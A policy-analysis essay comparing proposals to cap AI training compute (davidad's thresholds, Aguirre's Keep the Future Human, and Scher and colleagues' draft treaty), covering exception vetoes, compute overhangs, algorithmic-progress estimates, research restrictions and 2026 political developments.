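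A regulator could lower the training limit to account for these gains. By Ord's rule, it would have to ban training runs above about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to keep models below the equivalent of 10²⁷ FLOP despite a 10,000-fold increase in inference. Scher and colleagues chose a similar limit for other reasons. Ord suggests lowering the threshold only for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long inference, but he admits that this would make the regulation more complicated and its boundary less clear.

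The alternative is to regulate use directly. Ansari rated 20 ways of doing so and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself. The ratings are mainly one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five. Overall, the ratings suggest that a government could supervise how its own companies' models are used long before rival governments could supervise each other.

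### Getting an exception

davidad would let a run above the threshold go ahead if two groups agreed. A supermajority of the expert board would have to find the case for its safety mechanisms convincing, and the representatives of every party to the rules would have to assent. He doesn't say how large the supermajority should be or how many parties he had in mind.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let its technical body authorise supervised runs above the limit for activities that the body's director-general considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Members of the Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, could veto these exceptions. A government's failure to reply would block a run under davidad's rule but not under the treaty.

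Aguirre proposes no procedure for exempting individual runs. Governments could raise the cap for everyone if they judged it safe, and he suggests "provable safety guarantees" as the standard. Nobody can yet provide such guarantees for a large general-purpose model, so for now his ban would have no exceptions.

If each party with a veto independently has the same chance of approving a safe run, the number of parties greatly affects whether the run is allowed.

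| Chance that each party approves | 2 parties | 5 parties | 20 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 82% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 36% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 12% |

The expert board reduces the chance further. If it approved 80 per cent of safe runs, the chance with five parties would fall from 59 to 47 per cent.

Vetoes also protect against mistakes. If each party independently had an even chance of wrongly approving a dangerous run, two parties would let it through a quarter of the time, five parties 3 per cent of the time, and 20 parties about once in a million. The real protection would be weaker, because every government would read the same safety case and might rely on the same few experts.

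Governments don't vote independently either. If the 20 parties formed two blocs, each voting as one, a safe run would have the same 81 per cent chance of approval as with two parties. But a government might also refuse a safe run to hold back a competitor, or trade its consent for something unrelated. Any run that would give one country an advantage would therefore probably fail. The runs most likely to pass are joint projects whose results all the parties share.

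A less strict rule could avoid some of this. Keep the Future Human describes chips that stop working unless an outside "governor" keeps renewing their permission, and that permission could require signatures from a set number of governors instead of all of them. If each party has a 90 per cent chance of approving a safe run, the run would get at least four out of five votes 92 per cent of the time, and at least 16 out of 20 votes 96 per cent of the time. But the other parties could outvote the United States or China, and neither is likely to join on those terms.

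### Lost benefits

In the summer of 2024, the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz criticized the 10²⁶ threshold on a podcast, asking "what if that's the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer?" According to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, he was criticizing Biden's executive order and California's SB 1047. Those rules would have required reports and safety tests, but a company could still have trained the model. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, replied that the threshold excluded models already known to be harmless. His reply works for a testing rule, but davidad's default ban could stop the model Horowitz had in mind.

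Aguirre replies that people can get most of the benefits from what he calls Tool AI, systems that avoid combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. One of his examples of a capable but narrow system is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Keep the Future Human adds that the industry would still be enormous under compute caps, with companies making smaller models better and more specialised. Such models are plausibly enough for many medical problems, but nobody can show that they are enough for all of them. A size limit doesn't distinguish narrow models from general ones, so a very large cancer model would still need an exception of the kind the draft treaty offers.

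About 10 million people die of cancer each year. If a forbidden run had a 1 per cent chance of bringing a complete cure forward by one year, the ban would cause 100,000 deaths on average. Allowing the run would cause as many on average if it had a one in 80,000 chance of killing everyone on Earth. People who think the danger is real will consider one in 80,000 very low, while people who don't will count only the cancer deaths. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either probability, so the calculation shows only what the two sides disagree about.

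### Power over exceptions

Whoever grants exceptions decides who may build the most capable AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could also misuse the systems used to enforce the ban, including centralised chips and records of what researchers are working on. They argue that the current course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence first would put one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. As safeguards, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries.

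That comparison is convincing only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. Anyone else would be accepting certain surveillance to prevent a speculative concentration of power in a company. Aguirre concedes that, within a country, his plan would look much like nationalising computation, but he prefers that to a government taking over the most powerful AI software. He would limit the oversight to data about how the chips are running, with no direct access to the models or training data.

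Unanimity gives some protection here, since no government is likely to approve a rival's monopoly. But the draft treaty protects the two leading powers, the United States and China, better than anyone else, because they could allow each other's exceptions and the other parties would have no vote unless the two admitted them to the council.

### States outside the rules

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

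Even supporters of a prohibition oppose one that binds only a single country. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* calls an American ban on new data centres "a step of unilateral disarmament" and recommends conditional agreements, so that no country restrains itself alone. Aguirre's plan begins with an American pause, which the government could lift if other countries didn't take similar steps.

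The draft treaty would deny AI chips and the machines that make them to countries that don't join. Those countries could still rent computing power inside the coalition, where inspectors would check how they used it. If that failed, members could turn to sanctions and eventually to more forceful ways of disrupting a project. Barnett thinks military force might be necessary in extreme cases but worries that leaders would be unwilling to use it, which would make the threat less credible.

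Chip controls would work best while so few companies make advanced chips, but the prospect of a ban could weaken them. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, so a long public negotiation could leave more hidden hardware for inspectors to find.

### A ban that never ends

The draft treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift the restrictions once alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) has solved problems for years and experts agree that its methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project. They leave the details open, and world leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

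Because the treaty forbids building a superintelligence, nobody can test a method on one, and experts would have to agree on indirect evidence. The council also decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the ban in place indefinitely. Scher and colleagues accept the risk of a long halt. They think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough, and that it is safer to prepare for a long pause that leaders can later shorten.

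davidad's plan has a partial answer in the upper threshold's daily rise, which would eventually permit any given run without an exception. Developers who couldn't wait would have to rely on the exceptions. With 20 parties and a 90 per cent chance of approval from each, a company that applied once a year would wait about eight years on average. In practice a government that refused one year would probably refuse again the next, so the wait could be much longer.

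### The political position in late 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. None of these is a ban on runs above a fixed size. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

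President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On the same day, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

The United States could slow its own companies without measuring compute graphs. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a temporary pause during which companies would have to use all their compute on inference for outside users. A milder option would reserve, for example, 70 per cent for outside users and 25 per cent for transparent safety work, leaving 5 per cent for everything else. Inspectors would mainly need to tell training from inference, which is easier than tracing a model's ancestry. But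 a government that has promised not to slow AI development is unlikely to adopt either option, and neither would bind other countries.

Barnett expects the politics to get harder as people and businesses come to depend on AI and its developers gain influence. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is also pessimistic about international restraint, but argues that political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world.

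After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced on 25 September a US-China channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). This resembles the start of the gradual route that Scher and colleagues propose, in which governments begin with transparency and confidence-building and only later agree to limit training.

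## Revising the levels over time

davidad's thresholds would rise slightly every day on a published schedule, and a neutral international board of experts could vote to cut them after discoveries that save compute.

### The daily rise

davidad wants the rise because of what could happen at the end of a pause. Suppose governments freeze the largest permitted run at 10²⁶ FLOP for five years and then lift the limit. In the meantime developers would keep buying chips to run their existing models. If the size of run they could afford kept growing fourfold a year, they could start runs a thousand times larger on the day the freeze ended. They could also try five years of new methods at that size for the first time. Nobody would have seen a model of any size in between. People in the field call this build-up an overhang.

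davidad gives no rate for a gradual rise, but a limit that rose by 0.1 per cent a day would be 1.44 times as high after a year and 6.2 times as high after five. The largest legal run would take about three months to grow by 10 per cent, so each record-sized model would be close in size to one that inspectors had already examined.

The overhang would still grow if the limit rose this slowly. After five years, developers could afford runs about 165 times larger than the rules allowed, and a government that scrapped the rules would allow that jump all at once. To keep pace with fourfold annual growth, the limit would have to rise by 0.38 per cent a day, and the ban would then restrict almost nobody.

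Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would instead let its Executive Council limit annual chip production to enough to replace old chips and expand modestly, so that no country could stockpile chips and race ahead after leaving the treaty. This would shrink the overhang, but people would lose the services that the extra chips could have run.

A published schedule also permits larger runs over time, whether or not anyone has learned to make them safe. At 0.1 per cent a day, a run ten times the original prohibition threshold becomes legal after six years and four months. The inspection threshold rises too, so a run ten times its original level would no longer need an inspector. Under davidad's wording, the board lowers the thresholds in response to discoveries about efficiency, but it has no stated power to stop the rise because safety research has fallen behind.

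Neither Aguirre's proposal nor the draft treaty raises its limits automatically, so they stay fixed until someone decides that a higher limit is safe. If governments then raised the limit in one step, they would bring back the overhang. They could instead let it rise daily, but only while the board certifies that safety methods are good enough for the run sizes it will soon allow. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP would take 19 years at 0.1 per cent a day and just under two years at 1 per cent.

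### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The faster algorithms improve, the further the board has to cut the levels. Algorithmic progress is usually expressed as the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year, and Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60.

The low figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from DeepMind's 2022 scaling law, which relates a model's loss to its number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

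Loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the floor on loss, and the other letters are constants. The researchers replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow at a steady rate each year, so that a newer model counts as larger than an older one with the same number of parameters. Using the growth rates that best fitted models from 2012 to 2023, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. The estimate mainly covers the first large training run and largely leaves out post-training.

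Some other estimates are close to this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares it with a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and an estimate of about threefold based on the falling prices of open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, citing a 2024 study.

The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute by Aaron Scher, who also co-wrote the draft treaty. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training. For each level on an index of benchmark scores, he picked out the models that had reached it with less training compute than any model before them, then fitted a line to estimate how fast that minimum fell. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and an average using his own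 subjective weights was about 60-fold. For the following year he expected about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance of a figure between 2-fold and 200-fold.

One commenter on the post considered 60-fold an overestimate. Developers may have tuned newer models to do well on benchmarks. Newer models are also more likely to have been trained to reason at length, and such models may need less training compute partly because they use more compute per answer.

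*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models of similar estimated capability and found that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. It calls this method "quite unreliable" because there are so few data points. The method can produce absurd rates when the gap between two models is short. If one model matches another with a fifth of the compute a month later, the implied annual rate is 5¹², or about 244 million.

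Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 study and this one, reviews the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess is about 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. He admits that one of his papers wrongly assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. A critic calculated that correcting this could lower the estimated rate by a factor of up to nine.

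The estimates differ partly because they cover different years and different stages of training. Scher also measured how little compute developers needed to catch up with a capability that someone had already reached. That measure is relevant to the draft treaty's ban because the ban's threshold is below existing models. For a ban above the largest existing model, governments need to know how fast methods improve at the frontier, and the catch-up rate may be a poor guide to that.

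Better data accounts for part of the measured progress, and some of that data comes from larger models. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute. This is a gain of more than thirtyfold on the usual measure, but no gain under davidad's counting, which includes the teacher's training in the student's total. Thresholds on whole graphs might therefore need smaller cuts than thresholds on single runs. How much smaller is uncertain, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

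The benefit of a method can also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern transformers, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The paper estimated that the total gain at 10²³ FLOP exceeded 20,000-fold, mostly from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so this estimate is a very long extrapolation.

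### Adding the two movements together

If the limit rises by 0.1 per cent a day while methods improve, its effective level (the capability that a run at the limit can reach) grows much faster than the limit itself.

| Annual progress | Daily change in the limit that keeps its effective level constant | Effective level after a year of scheduled rises and no cuts | Halvings a year needed to cancel both progress and the rise |
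|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | −0.30% | 4.3 times higher | 2.1 |
| 10-fold | −0.63% | 14 times higher | 3.8 |
| 60-fold | −1.1% | 86 times higher | 6.4 |

At any of these rates, the cuts have to be larger than the rises. Even if governments want the effective level to grow 1.44-fold a year, a limit counted in FLOP would have to fall by about half each year if progress is 3-fold a year, and by 98 per cent if it is 60-fold.

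A published schedule of rises would therefore mislead developers about whether the limit was rising or falling. A company planning next year's run would care much more about how the board was likely to vote than about the schedule. Governments could avoid this by publishing a schedule for the effective level, but they would need an agreed way to convert it into FLOP, and the estimates above differ by a factor of 20.

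### Problems with voting for cuts

The board can act only on discoveries it knows about. Developers already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, and davidad's rule would give them another reason to do so. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed for training 7.2-fold. A company that made a similar discovery today could stay under the limit and train a model as capable as one that used to need 7.2 times the limit. If it published the method, the board would cut the limit by the same factor and cancel the advantage.

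A developer might instead tell the board how large the gain was but keep the method secret. If the board then cut a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP to 1.4 × 10²⁵, the developer could still train models as capable as those it was allowed before the discovery, but rivals using the old method would lose most of their permitted capability. A fair rule would require the developer to share the method, at least with competitors, and perhaps pay it for doing so.

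Inspectors could look for signs of a secret method without knowing what it was. Under the draft treaty, the technical body may test models trained within the limits to see how much capability a given amount of compute now produces. davidad's inspectors could do the same for models from runs above the inspection threshold. They would miss a method that a company developed in smaller runs and saved for later.

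The gain from even a published discovery is hard to quantify, because it may be larger or smaller at full size. Measuring it at the ban's level would require a run that might be too dangerous to allow. A cautious board would assume a large gain and might lower the levels too far.

A 60-day wait for a vote raises the effective level by another 20 per cent at 3-fold annual progress and almost doubles it at 60-fold. davidad asks for a process that is "very rapid" but still legally formal. The treaty's director-general could change a threshold at once if inaction posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and any member could veto approval. This is fast enough for most discoveries, but the United States or China could restore the old limit a month later by refusing to agree.

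Aguirre would give an international agency the power to revise the limit. The appendixes to Keep the Future Human would let the agency lower it "to compensate for better algorithms", but they set no deadline and describe no voting procedure. The agency might act faster than a council with vetoes, but companies would find its decisions harder to predict.

*LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) recommends ways to make such powers acceptable. Its advice concerns the draft of California's report on frontier AI and covers ordinary legislation, but most of it applies here. It advises lawmakers to name a competent body to do the updating, give it enough experts and data, and set dates for regular reviews. A clause stating the law's purpose would stop officials from stretching it to ordinary chatbots. Without such arrangements, the thresholds go out of date. The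 final version of SB 1047 had no updating mechanism except an adjustment for inflation.

They also point out that a threshold can become too strict if large models turn out to be harmless or easy to manage. The daily increase in davidad's limits would correct this only slowly, and his plan has no procedure for raising them faster.

### Runs already under way

davidad doesn't say what happens to a run that is legal when it starts and then exceeds a lowered limit. Suppose the ban is at 10²⁶ FLOP, a company is halfway through a run of 9 × 10²⁵, and the board cuts the limit to 5 × 10²⁵. If the company has to stop, it loses roughly $30 million in chip time at 2024 prices. If it may finish, other companies will rush to start large runs whenever they expect a cut.

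The discovery of a new training method doesn't make a run more dangerous if the developer keeps using the old one. Governments could therefore let such a run finish on condition that the developer doesn't adopt the new method during the run or in later fine-tuning. The draft treaty's existing rules would suit this condition, since developers must describe the training procedure in advance and may make only small, pre-approved changes.

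Counting ancestry makes the problem worse. If a model's graph already exceeds the new limit, its developer could not do even a small training run to fix a safety fault. This is another reason to exempt runs that add very little compute.

### Restricting research

Governments could try to prevent discoveries that would otherwise require lower limits. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and methods for spreading training over many unmonitored sites. The restrictions would also cover work on better AI chips and ways of making them. A division of the technical body would sort this research into a controlled category, which governments monitor, and a prohibited one. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work.

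They call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for them. Steady progress would eventually make home computers dangerous. A sudden advance like the transformer could come with little warning. An approach quite different from today's neural networks might need so little computation that it would stay below a compute limit.

To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. That figure understates the difficulty, because a small group with ordinary computers might be enough to develop a new approach. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and at least several million have basic technical knowledge of AI.

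Scientists would lose considerable freedom in their research. Work on medical diagnosis or drug discovery would stay legal, but a better training method for a medical model may also work for a general one. Researchers would therefore often have to ask officials whether they could continue or publish. Officials would also monitor people in neighbouring fields who had done nothing forbidden.

Scher and colleagues cite American precedents for restricting research, both by law and by voluntary agreement. Since 1946, US law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. Courts have not settled whether this violates the right to free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. The United States also used arms-export rules to hold back private work on cryptography until 1996. After the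 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists voluntarily agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Most of these restrictions covered a narrower subject than methods for training general-purpose AI.

Barnett describes how the restrictions could fail. Researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments might not let foreign inspectors into secret military programmes. If AI systems could do the research themselves, monitoring people would achieve much less. Scher and Thiergart think AI systems could reach that point relatively early, because much of the work is standard research and engineering.

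### How long compute limits can last

davidad's plan leaves research free, so the thresholds have to keep falling, and inspectors have to watch ever smaller groups of chips. At 3-fold annual progress, Scher and Thiergart calculate, a run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed only about 1,000 two years later.

Barnett argues that a training limit works only while dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the limit stay harmless. If progress continues, both conditions will eventually fail. He thinks compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if, for example, a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make everyone forget a method.

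The table gives estimates of when one H100, or the 16 that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, could reach a capability that now requires 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimates are based on a year of training at the treaty's assumed chip speed.

| Annual progress | 16 H100s | One H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.8 years | 7.3 years |
| 10-fold | 2.3 years | 3.5 years |
| 60-fold | 1.3 years | 2.0 years |

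Faster chips would shorten these times, but a ban could lengthen them by slowing progress, which the table assumes would continue at the same rate. If *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is right, much of the measured progress came from using a few methods in ever larger runs, so a limit on size would slow it. A comment on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most of the innovations would never have happened without cheaper computation, which researchers needed for trial and error. But a ban on the largest runs would still allow plenty of smaller experiments. Ho also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which he attributes mainly to better data.

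Compute limits could therefore last longer than the table suggests, but probably not for the decades intended under the draft treaty unless something else slows research. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He also warns that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. A government might keep lowering its thresholds on schedule and learn only afterwards that someone had trained a dangerous model on chips it had never thought worth monitoring.
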